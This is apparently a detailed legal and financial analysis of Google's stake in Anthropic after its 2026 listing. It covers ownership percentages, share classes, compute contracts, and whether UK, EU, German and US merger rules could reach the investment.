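The full $40 billion would still have taken Google well past 15%. The first $10 billion would have done so too if Google had started with 14%, but that figure was already a year old. The February round alone would have reduced a 14% stake to 12.9% if Google bought none of the new shares, and Microsoft and Nvidia had also agreed in late 2025 to invest. The first $10 billion would have kept Google below the 15% ceiling if it had started with less than about 12.8%.

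The limit on Google's ownership is also less binding than it appeared in 2025. Zinner gave the exact figure as 14.99% and reported that Google can waive the limit. While it applies, any investment that would take Google above it stays in an interest-free note.

Only Zinner gives the 14.99% figure, though the waiver has other support. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon has a similar limit of 12%, which it chose not to waive for the listing.

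### How Google paid the first $30 billion

All these calculations use April's price for the whole $40 billion, but Google made its later payments at much higher prices.

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. Google contributed several billion dollars under its existing commitment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026). The amount was probably $10 billion. *Anthropic closes record $65B Series H at a $965B valuation* (2026), an article on an anonymous investment site, counted $15 billion of earlier commitments from cloud companies in the round, including $5 billion from Amazon, which would leave $10 billion for Google. Alphabet's accounts also show its outstanding commitment falling by $10 billion, from $30 billion at the end of March to $20 billion at the end of June, according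 to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *谷歌(GOOGL.US)所持Anthropic股份估值飙升至1240亿美元* (2026).

The remaining $20 billion was a financing facility from which Anthropic could request money until December 2030 if it met the conditions. Google could defer payments tied to the revenue targets. Anthropic had not used any of the facility by 30 June.

The March agreement also gave Google an option to buy up to $10 billion of Class N shares, Anthropic's non-voting common stock, at the price that public investors paid in the listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported that any purchase would reduce the facility dollar for dollar. Google could therefore use the option without increasing its total commitment.

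Google used it in November, when it joined Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC in buying $26 billion of Class N shares. They bought the shares in a private placement (a sale to chosen investors) alongside the public offering. Google's purchase cut the facility to $10 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic received the money at once and no longer had to meet the conditions attached to that half of the facility.

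| Payment | Amount | Price | Share of Anthropic bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in April 2026 | $10 billion | $350 billion valuation, before the February money | 2.6% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $965 billion valuation, if Google paid the May price | 1.0% |
| November 2026 | About $10 billion | $83 a share | 0.9% |
| Still available to Anthropic | Up to $10 billion | Not public | Not known |

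The three payments together bought about 4.5% of Anthropic, measured at the time of each purchase. At April's price, the same $30 billion would have bought 7.3%.

### What closed in November

Three days before the sale closed, Anthropic expected Google to buy 135,135,135 shares, based on a price of $74, the middle of its estimated range. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83. At that price, $10 billion buys 120,481,927 shares, about 14.7 million fewer.

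Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 313,253,007 Class N shares to the seven companies for about $26.0 billion. The announcement did not break down the purchases by company, but Lichtenberg and Zinner, who both used the final prospectus, put Google's at about $10 billion.

Google almost certainly did not need the clause that would have moved money above its ownership limit into a note. The 313,253,007 shares cost $419 less than $26 billion, the full amount the companies had agreed to pay for shares. If part of Google's money had gone into a note, the total paid for shares would have been lower unless another buyer had made up the difference.

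The final prospectus put Google's holding at 13.4%, down from the 13.7% that Anthropic had projected a day or two earlier. The higher share price gave Google fewer shares for its money, and Anthropic also enlarged the public offering, selling 956 million shares instead of 801 million. The banks that managed the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which reduced Google's holding to between 13.2% and 13.3%.

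Google owned 1.77 billion shares after the listing, according to Lichtenberg. If those were 13.4% of the total, Anthropic had about 13.2 billion shares before the banks used their option. Excluding the shares Anthropic sold in November, Google's stake just before the listing works out to about 13.8%, counting notes that converted into shares at the listing. Without the private placement, the stake would have fallen to about 12.6%. Google's $10 billion purchase therefore offset only part of the dilution from the listing, and its percentage still fell.

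Different ways of counting shares explain some figures that otherwise seem to conflict:

- **Anthropic's value.** Fortune valued the company at $1.5 trillion at the offer price, but 13.2 billion shares at $83 are worth about $1.1 trillion. The larger figure presumably includes shares that Anthropic may issue later to employees and to holders of its notes.
- **Amazon's stake.** Amazon owned 14.6% of the issued shares after the listing. If it converted all its remaining notes, it would own 23.6%, and Google's share would fall to about 12%.
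- **The ownership limits.** Amazon ended up with 14.6% even though it had a 12% limit and did not waive it. Either the contract counts shares that Anthropic has not yet issued, or the limit applies only to converting notes. Google's 13.4% may therefore be further from its own limit than it appears.

If Google spent the remaining $10 billion on shares at $83 each, it would own about 14% of Anthropic. After investing the full $40 billion, it would own the same percentage as in early 2025, rather than the 22% implied by April's price.

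Lichtenberg put Google's total investment before the listing at about $23 billion. Google invested $20 billion of that under the 2026 agreement and about $3 billion in earlier years. Press reports from those earlier years add up to a little over $4.3 billion, so probably either Google did not pay everything it had promised or the reports counted some of the money twice.

Google's percentage stake has barely changed since 2025, but its value has risen from about $8.4 billion at the January 2025 valuation to $147 billion at the offer price. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet recorded about $77 billion in unrealised gains on private investments, and a person familiar with the matter attributed most of the portfolio's value to Anthropic. The simple formula for Google's incentive to compete depends only on the percentage, so its result has hardly changed. But a 10% fall in Anthropic's share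 price from $83 would now reduce the value of Google's holding by almost $15 billion, which gives Google's managers more reason to care how Anthropic performs.

### Who controls the votes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
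| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, through a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers most questions that go to shareholders, but it elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders can decide those three seats alone. The trust elects the other four, though one of those seats needs an additional approval. The trust has five trustee positions with renewable one-year terms, and existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote.

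Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders would largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stayed, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. If enough founders left, the trust would take over. Google has no formal role in either case.

Google would have little power even with ordinary voting shares. If every Class N share could vote, Google's holding of about 13.25% would give it only 6.6% of the general vote, because the founders' single share carries 50.1% and the other shares would split the rest. Google therefore loses less influence by having no votes than it would in a company without a controlling shareholder.

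Class N shares can still vote in the rare cases where the law requires it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, included this exception, and the company kept it in the November amendment. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, generally lets a class of shareholders vote on charter changes that would harm that class's rights. Google could use such a vote to protect its shares, but not to set Claude's prices or choose its products.

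### How much Anthropic depends on Google

Anthropic relies much less on Google's money than it did in its early years. Mowshowitz calculated from the October filing that the company had raised $141 billion, so Google's $23 billion was about 16% of the total. Anthropic then received $117.6 billion, before fees, from the listing and the private placement, and Google provided less than a tenth of it. At the end of September, before the listing, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Sean. Anthropic would therefore not have much to fear if Google threatened to withhold the last $10 billion of the facility.

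Anthropic depends more heavily on Google for compute. Its minimum commitment of $121.3 billion covers April 2026 to July 2033, under a contract that the companies signed in March 2026 and revised several times through October. Anthropic can end the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

Spread evenly, the minimum comes to about $16.5 billion a year, close to the $17.0 billion in revenue Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. The total minimum is about 3.7 times the $33 billion Google has invested, whereas the ratio was about 1.2 in the period FTC staff studied. Google's investment can therefore cover only a small part of Anthropic's bill, and most of the money will have to come from customers and other investors.

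The minimum does not include further TPU capacity that Anthropic has agreed to buy for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic expects this to cost between $125 billion and $150 billion, depending on prices and how much capacity arrives. Google will supply some of the capacity and other companies will supply the rest, so Anthropic will be able to use Google's chips without relying entirely on Google's cloud.

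Google's $121.3 billion is about 14% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had committed to spend on compute and infrastructure by early November. This understates Google's importance, because some of the other contracts are easier to leave. Cancellation rights or unmet preconditions apply to $213.8 billion of the total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Excluding that amount, Google's share is about 18%. Most of Anthropic's long-term spending still goes to other suppliers, and the company told investors that it can move work between types of chip based on price and performance, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026).

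Long-term totals don't fully capture Google's leverage, however. If Google delayed a large delivery of chips, Anthropic might not find replacements quickly, even if it had many other contracts. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that cloud providers might put their own needs or those of other customers first, "including competitors in which they have invested". Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that Google has done this.

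Cloud companies' marketplaces also brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48% in the same period of 2025. The 2026 share was about $14.6 billion out of $33.2 billion. It combines sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Google's part is smaller. Customers who could no longer buy Claude from Google could still buy it from Amazon, Microsoft or Anthropic itself.

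Losing one marketplace would still be costly if customers preferred to keep all their computing with one provider. The marketplaces also let each cloud company see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on its own platform, as Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus.

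## Would UK and EU merger rules reach the larger investment?

UK merger rules could apply to Google's larger investment only if Google has gained material influence over Anthropic since 2024, and the public evidence suggests that it has not. The size condition, which the CMA left undecided in 2024, would no longer be an obstacle. EU merger law is harder to use because it applies only when one company gains control of another. German law covers some influence short of control, but it is hard to apply to a stake without voting rights.

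### The size tests since January 2025

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 changed the UK thresholds for mergers that completed on or after 1 January 2025, according to Burges Salmon's *Recent developments in the UK merger control and antitrust regimes*. All of Google's 2026 purchases therefore fall under the new rules. A merger has to pass one of three tests, which the law firm Blake Morgan summarised in Blake Morgan's *UK competition law reforms explained*:

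| Test | Requirement | Google and Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | The target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million (previously £70 million) | Probably met |
| Share of supply | The firms together account for at least 25% of the UK supply of something, the deal increased that share, and at least one of them has UK turnover above £10 million | Depends on which product the CMA chooses |
| Hybrid | One firm has at least 33% of the UK supply of something and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a UK connection | Almost certainly met |

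The new hybrid test makes the biggest difference. The CMA's guidance requires no overlap between the two companies' activities, according to Sidley's *Antitrust/Competition Update* (2025), so Google can meet the test through its search engine alone, which handles more than 90% of general searches in the UK. The CMA redacted Google's UK turnover from its 2024 decision, but the test's £350 million turnover threshold is 0.14% of the £243 billion that the CMA recorded as Google's worldwide turnover for 2023. Anthropic has the necessary UK connection because it sells Claude to British customers.

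The share of supply test would be harder for the CMA to meet. OpenAI's estimate of US market shares in December 2024 put Gemini and Claude at 10% combined, well short of the 25% threshold. The CMA could choose a narrower product, such as models for software developers, where Claude is probably stronger. But it would have little reason to do so, because Google's share of search already satisfies the hybrid test.

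### How much of Anthropic's revenue would have to be British?

The turnover test uses the target's last completed financial year, according to BCLP's *New year, new UK merger control thresholds*. For Google's purchases in 2026, that year is 2025, when £100 million was worth about $130 million. The share of Anthropic's revenue that would have to come from the UK is therefore:

Required UK share = $130 million ÷ Anthropic's revenue for the year

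Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). In September 2025, the company announced that its annualised revenue (recent monthly sales multiplied by twelve) had risen from about $1 billion at the start of the year to more than $5 billion by August. A reasonable guess for the full year's revenue is $4 billion to $5 billion, and the table also includes totals outside that range.

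| Anthropic's revenue | UK share needed to pass £100 million |
|---|---|
| $3 billion | 4.3% |
| $4.5 billion | 2.9% |
| $6 billion | 2.2% |
| $33.2 billion (first nine months of 2026) | 0.4% |

The CMA redacted Anthropic's UK turnover in 2024, and reports on the company's prospectus give no newer figure. UK turnover can't have exceeded Anthropic's revenue from outside the US, which was about a third of its 2025 total, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If total revenue was $4.5 billion, the UK would have had to provide about 9% of the non-US revenue to meet the turnover threshold. That is plausible for a large, English-speaking economy, but not certain.

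For a purchase in 2027, the CMA would use Anthropic's 2026 revenue. The share required from the UK would then be less than 0.4% of the total, and it would be very surprising if UK revenue fell short of that.

### Has Google gained material influence?

Google's formal position as a shareholder has hardly changed since the CMA found no material influence in 2024. It has more shares but still no ordinary votes and no right to board seats. According to Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026), material influence generally covers stakes of 25% or more, and smaller stakes that come with something extra, such as a board seat. Google owns a little over 13%, and even at 25% its Class N shares would not let it block major resolutions.

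The founders' control also makes it less likely that Google could gain influence through other shareholders. Since the listing, Google could persuade every other shareholder and still lose a vote. However, the founders' votes do not protect Anthropic from a supplier's influence, because the founders need chips as much as any other managers would.

Google's consultation rights are harder to assess. Companies often end early investors' special rights when they list their shares, so the listing may have removed or narrowed these rights. If the rights are unchanged, the CMA's 2024 reasoning about them would still apply.

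Google's investment is far larger than it was in 2024, but Anthropic needs the money less. Google could perhaps delay the last $10 billion of its commitment, but Anthropic's large cash reserves make that a weak threat.

Anthropic's compute commitments to Google are the best argument for a different result. The CMA relied partly on Amazon's position as Anthropic's primary cloud provider. According to Sean, by November 2026 Anthropic had promised Google at least $121.3 billion, compared with $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Google's minimum is about 40 times the $3 billion commitment the press reported during the FTC's study.

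Anthropic nevertheless continued to call Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner" in a 2026 funding announcement on the website of its investor GIC. Both can be true because a minimum commitment sets what Anthropic must pay over several years and doesn't show whose chips it uses most today. The CMA would need up-to-date versions of the figures it redacted in 2024 on how much of Anthropic's compute comes from Google and how quickly Anthropic could replace it.

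Anthropic has also found more suppliers. Besides the new capacity from Amazon, the same announcement described a joint agreement with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom for TPUs, and one with SpaceX for access to its Colossus data centres. Claude was the first leading model available on all three of the largest cloud platforms. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic uses Nvidia, AMD and Amazon chips as well as Google's.

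Broadcom's financing reduces Anthropic's dependence on Google's money more than on Google's technology. Rijo found in the published contracts that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic instead of cash rent for equipment. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if issued during a period of breach. Anthropic can therefore get chips on credit without borrowing from Google. Judging by the joint agreement, the equipment is probably TPUs, in which case Anthropic will still be using chips that Google designs.

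Google's position at Anthropic is also weaker than Microsoft's was at OpenAI, where the CMA found that Microsoft had material influence. Google is one of several suppliers to Anthropic, and other companies and investors have put in far more money than Google has. On the public evidence, the CMA would probably reach the same conclusion about Google as it did in 2024.

Internal documents would be the evidence most likely to change this answer. If they showed that Anthropic had dropped a product, changed a price or avoided a dispute because it feared losing Google's chips, the large number of other suppliers would matter much less. The CMA would not need such proof to open an inquiry, and it has a better reason to look than it did in 2024 because Google's compute contract is now larger.

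### How long does the CMA have?

The CMA's four-month period runs from a deal's completion or from the date the important facts became public, whichever is later, according to the law firm Reed Smith. New funding does not reopen the 2024 case, but the CMA could review a later change that gave Google material influence for the first time.

Google announced its first $10 billion on 24 April 2026, so the period for that purchase, taken alone, probably ended in late August. The CMA could try to argue that the important facts emerged only on 26 October, when Anthropic published its contracts with Google. That would extend the period to late February 2027. Google could reply that the April announcement had already disclosed the price, the maximum investment and the new computing capacity.

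The CMA may not need that argument, because the Enterprise Act 2002 lets it treat a series of purchases within two years as if they all happened on the date of the last one. It could therefore combine Google's 2026 purchases and date them to 20 November, when Anthropic's private placement closed, which would extend the time for a review to about 20 March 2027. The CMA would still have to show that the purchases and contracts together had given Google material influence, because without it the stake would not count as a merger.

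### The duty to report share purchases

Google also has to report some share purchases to the CMA before they happen, because it has strategic market status, a UK designation for powerful digital firms. The CMA gave Google that status for its mobile platform on 22 October 2025 and made a separate designation for search, according to AiSeek's *CMA designates Google’s mobile platform with strategic market status* (2026). The reporting duty covers purchases in every industry, according to the CMA's *Guidance on the mergers reporting requirements for SMS firms* (2024), although neither designation concerns AI investments.

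Under *Part 1 Digital Markets* of the 2024 Act, Google must report a purchase of existing or new shares if it meets all three of these conditions:

- Google's percentage of the company's shares or votes rises to 15% or more, or above 25% or 50%.
- Google has paid or promised at least £25 million for its shares in total, including earlier purchases and conditional payments.
- The company does business in the UK or supplies customers there.

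Anthropic easily meets the financial and UK-connection conditions, so only the percentage Google holds matters. The 15% threshold counts non-voting shares because the Act refers to "shares or voting rights" and measures the two separately. Google could therefore cross it without holding any voting rights.

The Act measures shares by their nominal value, the small face value a company assigns to each, as a percentage of issued share capital. If all Anthropic's shares have the same nominal value, the calculation is a simple share count. Issued capital includes even shares with no claim on profits, such as the Class E shares for employees, so a large issue of those could make Google's percentage under the Act lower than its economic stake.

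After the listing, Google owned about 1.77 billion of Anthropic's roughly 13.35 billion shares. To reach 15%, it would have to buy about 274 million newly issued shares. At the offer price of $83, these would cost $22.7 billion, more than twice what remains of its $40 billion commitment. Google could also reach 15% without buying anything, because the CMA counts increases that result from share buybacks, but Anthropic would have to buy back almost 12% of its shares.

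It is harder to tell whether Google crossed 15% in April, because its exact stake just before that purchase is not public. The lack of a public report proves little, because the CMA has a general duty to keep companies' confidential information private. If Google already owned 15% of the issued shares before its designation, the next threshold would be 25%.

The 14.99% ceiling that Zinner reported would keep Google just below the 15% threshold. That may be why the companies chose the number, though the 2025 court filings show that a limit of about 15% existed before Google's designation. Any money above the ceiling would go into a note, which is debt, not issued share capital, so it probably does not count until it converts. A note that Google can convert at any time might be treated differently, because the Act has special rules on rights that a holder can use only in certain circumstances.

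Google could still have to report despite the ceiling. It can waive the ceiling, and would then have to report before crossing 15%. The ceiling may also be measured differently from the reporting threshold. In 2024 the CMA recorded Google's stake as a percentage of "fully diluted equity", which includes shares that a company may issue later, while the reporting duty counts only issued shares. After the listing, Google's stake was a little over 13% of the issued shares, but would be about 12% if Amazon converted all its notes. At that ratio, 14.99% of the fully diluted total would be more than 16% of the issued shares, so Google could have to report even while complying with its contract.

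Google would send the CMA a report of about five pages on the deal, the reasons for it and Anthropic's competitors. The CMA would have five working days to confirm that the report was complete, and Google would then have to wait another five before completing the purchase, unless the CMA let it go ahead sooner. The clause that Judge Mehta rejected in the American search case would have required at least 30 days' notice.

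Even if Google reported the purchase, the CMA would have to find material influence before treating it as a merger. The CMA can also investigate purchases that Google had no duty to report. If Google decides that a purchase falls below the reporting thresholds, the CMA can ask it to explain why and provide evidence.

### Proposals to narrow the UK tests

In January 2026 the UK government proposed limits on how the CMA decides whether it can review a deal. The consultation, *Refining our competition regime*, is part of a wider plan to promote economic growth. Lawyers have complained about the current tests for years. Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* describes the CMA's merger jurisdiction as one of the broadest in the world and finds that new guidance in October 2025 made it only somewhat clearer.

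The government wants to limit the CMA to six measures when it applies the share of supply test, according to the law firm Wiggin: value, cost, price, quantity, capacity and number of workers. The CMA can currently use other measures too. The change could affect many mergers, because the CMA relied on this test in over three-quarters of its Phase 1 cases in the previous three years, according to Paul Weiss' *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes*. It would make little difference to Google, whose share of UK search is far above 33% by any ordinary measure.

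The proposed change to material influence could matter much more. The CMA can now consider anything that might give an investor influence, but the government wants to limit it to a closed list of factors. This would rule out the open-ended search for other sources of influence that the CMA made in its 2024 review. If the list also left out commercial dependence, the CMA could no longer count Anthropic's need for Google's chips, which is the best argument for reviewing the partnership again. If the list included dependence, the result for Google would probably be the same as today.

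In its response to the consultation, the CMA supports "the vast majority" of the government's plans. The law firm Ashurst thinks the changes to the two tests do not go far enough to make reviews predictable. A&O Shearman raised concerns about political pressure in *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*. It warned that closer oversight of the CMA's decisions could make the regulator less independent, and noted that the proposals came almost exactly a year after the government had removed the CMA's chair. The government promised legislation "as soon as Parliamentary time allows". The existing tests apply until Parliament passes it.

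### Why EU merger law requires control

The European Commission can review a deal under the EU Merger Regulation only if the deal is a "concentration", meaning a lasting change in who controls a company. Control means the ability to exercise decisive influence, for example by appointing most of the directors or vetoing the budget or business plan. Willkie contrasts this with the lower UK standard of material influence.

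Ryanair's stake in its rival Aer Lingus shows how much the difference can matter. The Commission blocked Ryanair's takeover bid in 2007, but decided it could not make Ryanair sell the minority stake it had already bought, because the stake did not give it control. The EU's General Court agreed in 2010. The UK authorities then reviewed the same stake, which was almost 30%, and found that it gave Ryanair material influence over Aer Lingus. In 2013 they ordered Ryanair to reduce it to 5%.

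Google has less power over Anthropic than Ryanair had over Aer Lingus, since Ryanair could vote its shares. Under the Commission's guidance, a very important long-term supply contract can give a company control in exceptional cases, when combined with a structural link such as a shareholding. Google has both a contract and a shareholding. But the Commission would have to show that Google could determine Anthropic's strategy, which would be difficult given the founders' votes and Anthropic's contracts with Google's competitors. In 2024 the Commission decided that even Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI.

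The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, does not cover a purchase that leaves Google without control. Article 14 requires designated "gatekeepers", including Google's parent Alphabet, to tell the Commission about planned deals in the digital sector, even when the companies are too small for ordinary merger review. But it applies only to concentrations as the Merger Regulation defines them, which require a change of control. National authorities cannot refer the purchase to the Commission under the Merger Regulation either, because referrals also require a concentration.

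In 2014 the European Commission proposed extending merger review to minority stakes in competitors or related companies. The review would have covered stakes of about 20% or more, or 5% or more if the investor also had something like a board seat or access to sensitive information. Google's stake could have qualified because Google has access to Anthropic's information. The proposal never became law, partly because companies objected to extra paperwork for deals that rarely cause harm.

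EU competition law can still apply outside merger review. In *Philip Morris* (1987), the EU's highest court accepted that buying a minority stake in a competitor could break the ban on anti-competitive agreements if the stake became a means of influencing the competitor's conduct. The Commission would need evidence of that influence, so it would face much the same difficulty as the CMA.

### How German law reaches smaller stakes

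Germany requires companies to notify its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, of some purchases that don't give the buyer control. One rule covers purchases that bring the buyer's stake to 25% of a company's capital or votes. Non-voting shares count toward the 25% because the rule includes capital, but Google owns only about half that much of Anthropic.

A separate rule has no minimum percentage and covers any link that gives a company "competitively significant influence" over another. In 2008 the Bundeskartellamt used it against the Austrian company A-TEC, which had bought 13.75% of the copper producer Norddeutsche Affinerie. That stake was close in size to Google's, but A-TEC could vote its shares. So few other shareholders attended meetings that A-TEC came close to having a blocking minority, and it knew the copper industry better than they did. Google cannot gain influence that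 way because it has no votes and the founders have a majority.

The deal would be large enough for German merger review. The usual threshold for the smaller company is €17.5 million of German turnover, which is about 0.4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue if that revenue was $4.5 billion. In 2023 the Bundeskartellamt decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fell outside merger review because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany when Microsoft first invested in 2019. Google could not make the same argument for its 2026 purchases.

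The Bundeskartellamt would instead have to find influence in Google's other rights as an investor, such as the right to consult with management or receive information. Under German law the influence must come at least partly from the shareholding, so Anthropic's dependence on Google's chips would not be enough by itself.

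## Did US merger law require Google to report the investment, and can it still be challenged?

Google probably did not have to report its 2026 purchases to the US antitrust agencies, because the HSR Act covers shares that can elect directors and Google's shares cannot. The government can still challenge the purchases under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Section 7 applies to shares with or without votes and sets no deadline for a government challenge. But the government would have trouble winning on the public evidence.

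### What companies have to report

The HSR Act applies when a buyer acquires voting securities, assets, or an interest in a business that is not a corporation, such as a partnership. If the deal is large enough and no exemption applies, the companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually 30 days, before closing. For deals closing on or after 17 February 2026, the minimum deal size is $133.9 million, according to Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026* (2026).

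The minimum applies to everything the buyer will hold after the deal, as Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) explains. An investor that already owns $100 million of a company's voting shares would therefore cross it by buying another $40 million.

Google's first payment in April was about 75 times the minimum, so only the type of security could keep it outside the Act. FTC rules define voting securities as those that let their holder vote for directors "at present or upon conversion". Shares that can never gain such a vote do not count. A lawyer once described to FTC staff a deal in which the buyer was acquiring all of a company's shares, paying about $10.3 million for the voting shares and $49.7 million for the non-voting shares. Staff confirmed that only the $10.3 million counted.

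"Convertible voting securities" are shares or notes that have no vote now but can be converted into voting shares later. An investor can buy any amount of them without reporting the purchase, under the exemption in CustomsMobile's *Acquisitions of convertible voting securities*. But the investor may have to report before converting them, because conversion counts as an acquisition under the rule in CustomsMobile's *Conversion and acquisition*. Berkshire Hathaway paid $896,000 in 2014 for failing to file before it exchanged notes issued by the building materials company USG for voting shares, according to vLex's *Not Just Mergers FTC Highlights Commonly Missed HSR Reportable Transactions*.

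Some exclusive licences also count as acquisitions of assets. Google's right to distribute Claude is not exclusive, so the distribution agreement probably did not require a report either.

### How the rules apply to each investment

The Act applies when Google acquires securities, so each part of the $40 billion commitment depends on what Google receives for its money.

| Investment | What Google receives | Did Google have to report it? |
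|---|---|---|
| April 2026: $10 billion | Non-voting preferred shares | Probably not |
| Second quarter of 2026: about $10 billion | Not public, but Google is not known to hold any voting shares | Probably not |
| November 2026: about $10 billion | Class N shares | Probably not |
| Up to $10 billion still available | Nothing until Anthropic draws the money | Not yet; later, only if Google receives voting shares |
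| Convertible notes | Loans that can become non-voting shares | Probably not |

The revenue targets attached to the later $30 billion affect when Google has to pay, but they make no difference to reporting because they do not give Google a vote.

Unlike Berkshire's notes, Google's convert only into non-voting shares, according to the CMA's *Full text decision*. The FTC defines a conversion as an exchange for securities that already entitle the holder to vote for directors, which Class N shares do not do. Mowshowitz described Anthropic's notes as "already de facto converted" before the listing, but even a formal exchange for Class N shares would not have given Google a vote.

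### Do Class N shares count because a buyer could vote them?

Class N shares are the hardest case because an unaffiliated buyer could generally vote them. If Google sold two million of them to a pension fund at $83 each, the fund would hold $166 million of voting shares and have to report the purchase unless an exemption applied. Google would have no vote before or after the sale.

The FTC's definition of voting securities covers those that give "the owner or holder thereof" a vote on conversion. On one reading, Class N shares are not voting securities while Google owns them, because Google will no longer own them by the time they gain votes. On a broader reading, they are convertible voting securities, because the same shares can eventually vote. Google could normally buy them without reporting under either reading, because the exemption for convertible securities would apply under the second.

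The closest recent guidance supports this conclusion. In March 2025 a lawyer asked FTC staff about shares that could vote only for a director whose seat did not yet exist, and staff replied that these were voting securities. On 12 September 2025 staff withdrew that answer and wrote that shares with "future, uncertain rights to vote" for directors are voting securities but may qualify for the exemption. Class N shares give Google an even weaker claim to a vote, since Google itself could vote them only if their terms changed.

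Two older exchanges point the same way:

- In 2003 FTC staff considered a class of shares that would gain votes if the whole company was sold. They noted that the class might count as voting stock because it would probably convert before the buyer acquired it. Their concern was with the buyer's purchase, which would correspond to the pension fund's purchase in the example above.
- In 2005 a lawyer asked FTC staff about shares that might gain extra votes later, probably if the company performed badly. The lawyer recorded their agreement that this possibility did not make the original deal reportable.

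None of this guidance binds the FTC's commissioners, and none of it concerns shares exactly like Anthropic's. In the September 2025 answer, staff said the exemption might apply only "absent 801.90 issues". Under Rule 801.90, the agencies ignore any arrangement whose purpose is to avoid reporting and look at the substance of the deal.

A secret agreement for a friendly buyer to vote Google's former shares as Google instructed could break the rule. So could giving Google non-voting shares for a few weeks while the companies prepared to exchange them for voting ones. There is no public evidence of either. Google has held non-voting stock since its first investment, and six other companies bought Class N shares on the same day in November, so Anthropic evidently did not create the class just to help Google avoid one filing.

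Class N shares can also vote when the law requires it, but the HSR definition of voting securities concerns votes for directors. A lawyer made the same point to FTC staff about non-voting shares that state law allowed to vote on a merger. Another lawyer asked FTC staff about an investor with a contractual right to choose directors. The answer might be different in that case, but Google has no such right.

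### Could Google have claimed to be a passive investor?

If Class N shares counted as ordinary voting shares, Google would need another exemption. The HSR Act exempts an investor that buys voting shares "solely for the purpose of investment" and ends up with no more than 10% of them. The investor must not intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions.

Google would find the investment-only exemption hard to use if its consultation rights survived the listing. *Further Guidance HSR Act Investment Only Exemption* (2016) describes an investor who wanted to send management a letter suggesting other ways to structure a takeover or raise its price. FTC staff considered such a letter inconsistent with passive investment. Google could reply that it has a right to give advice but does not intend to use it to influence Anthropic's decisions. It would still have to explain why a competitor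 should count as a passive investor, since the FTC said when it issued the rules in 1978 that competing with the company is a sign an investor may not be passive.

The penalty for failing to make a required report would be very small compared with Google's investment. At the 2025 maximum of $53,088 a day, the penalty for not reporting the April purchase would have reached about $12 million by 5 December 2026.

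There is no public sign that Google filed an HSR report for its 2026 purchases or that the agencies cleared them. This is only weak evidence that Google did not file, because the HSR Act requires the agencies to keep filings confidential, and they usually publish a notice only when they let companies close a deal before the waiting period ends.

### Why an unreported purchase can still be illegal

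Whether or not a deal must be reported in advance under the HSR Act, its legality depends on Section 7, which covers the purchase of "the whole or any part" of another company's stock, with no minimum price or percentage. Google's non-voting shares are covered because they are stock. It is less clear whether a convertible note counts before it converts.

A filing would not have protected Google from a later challenge. The HSR Act expressly allows the agencies to challenge a deal after the waiting period ends, even if they took no action at the time. Customers, competitors and states can sue too. The Justice Department investigated a 2012 merger by the door maker Jeld-Wen and took no action, but a customer sued four years after the merger closed. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld an order for Jeld-Wen to sell a factory it had acquired in the merger.

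Section 7 has its own exception for investors. The buyer must acquire the stock solely for investment and must not use it "by voting or otherwise" to lessen competition substantially. Google's lack of votes helps with only part of this test, because Google could still lose the exception if it used its position as a shareholder to persuade Anthropic not to cut prices.

The leading case on old minority stakes is *United States v. du Pont*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1957. The chemical company du Pont had bought 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. The government sued in 1949, arguing that the stake gave du Pont an unfair advantage in selling paint and fabrics to the carmaker. The Court ruled that the government could sue whenever a stake threatened to harm competition, with the threat judged as of the time of the suit. It also rejected du Pont's claim to be only an investor.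 In 1917 du Pont's treasurer had predicted that the stake would secure General Motors' paint business, and by the late 1940s du Pont was supplying about two-thirds of the carmaker's paint.

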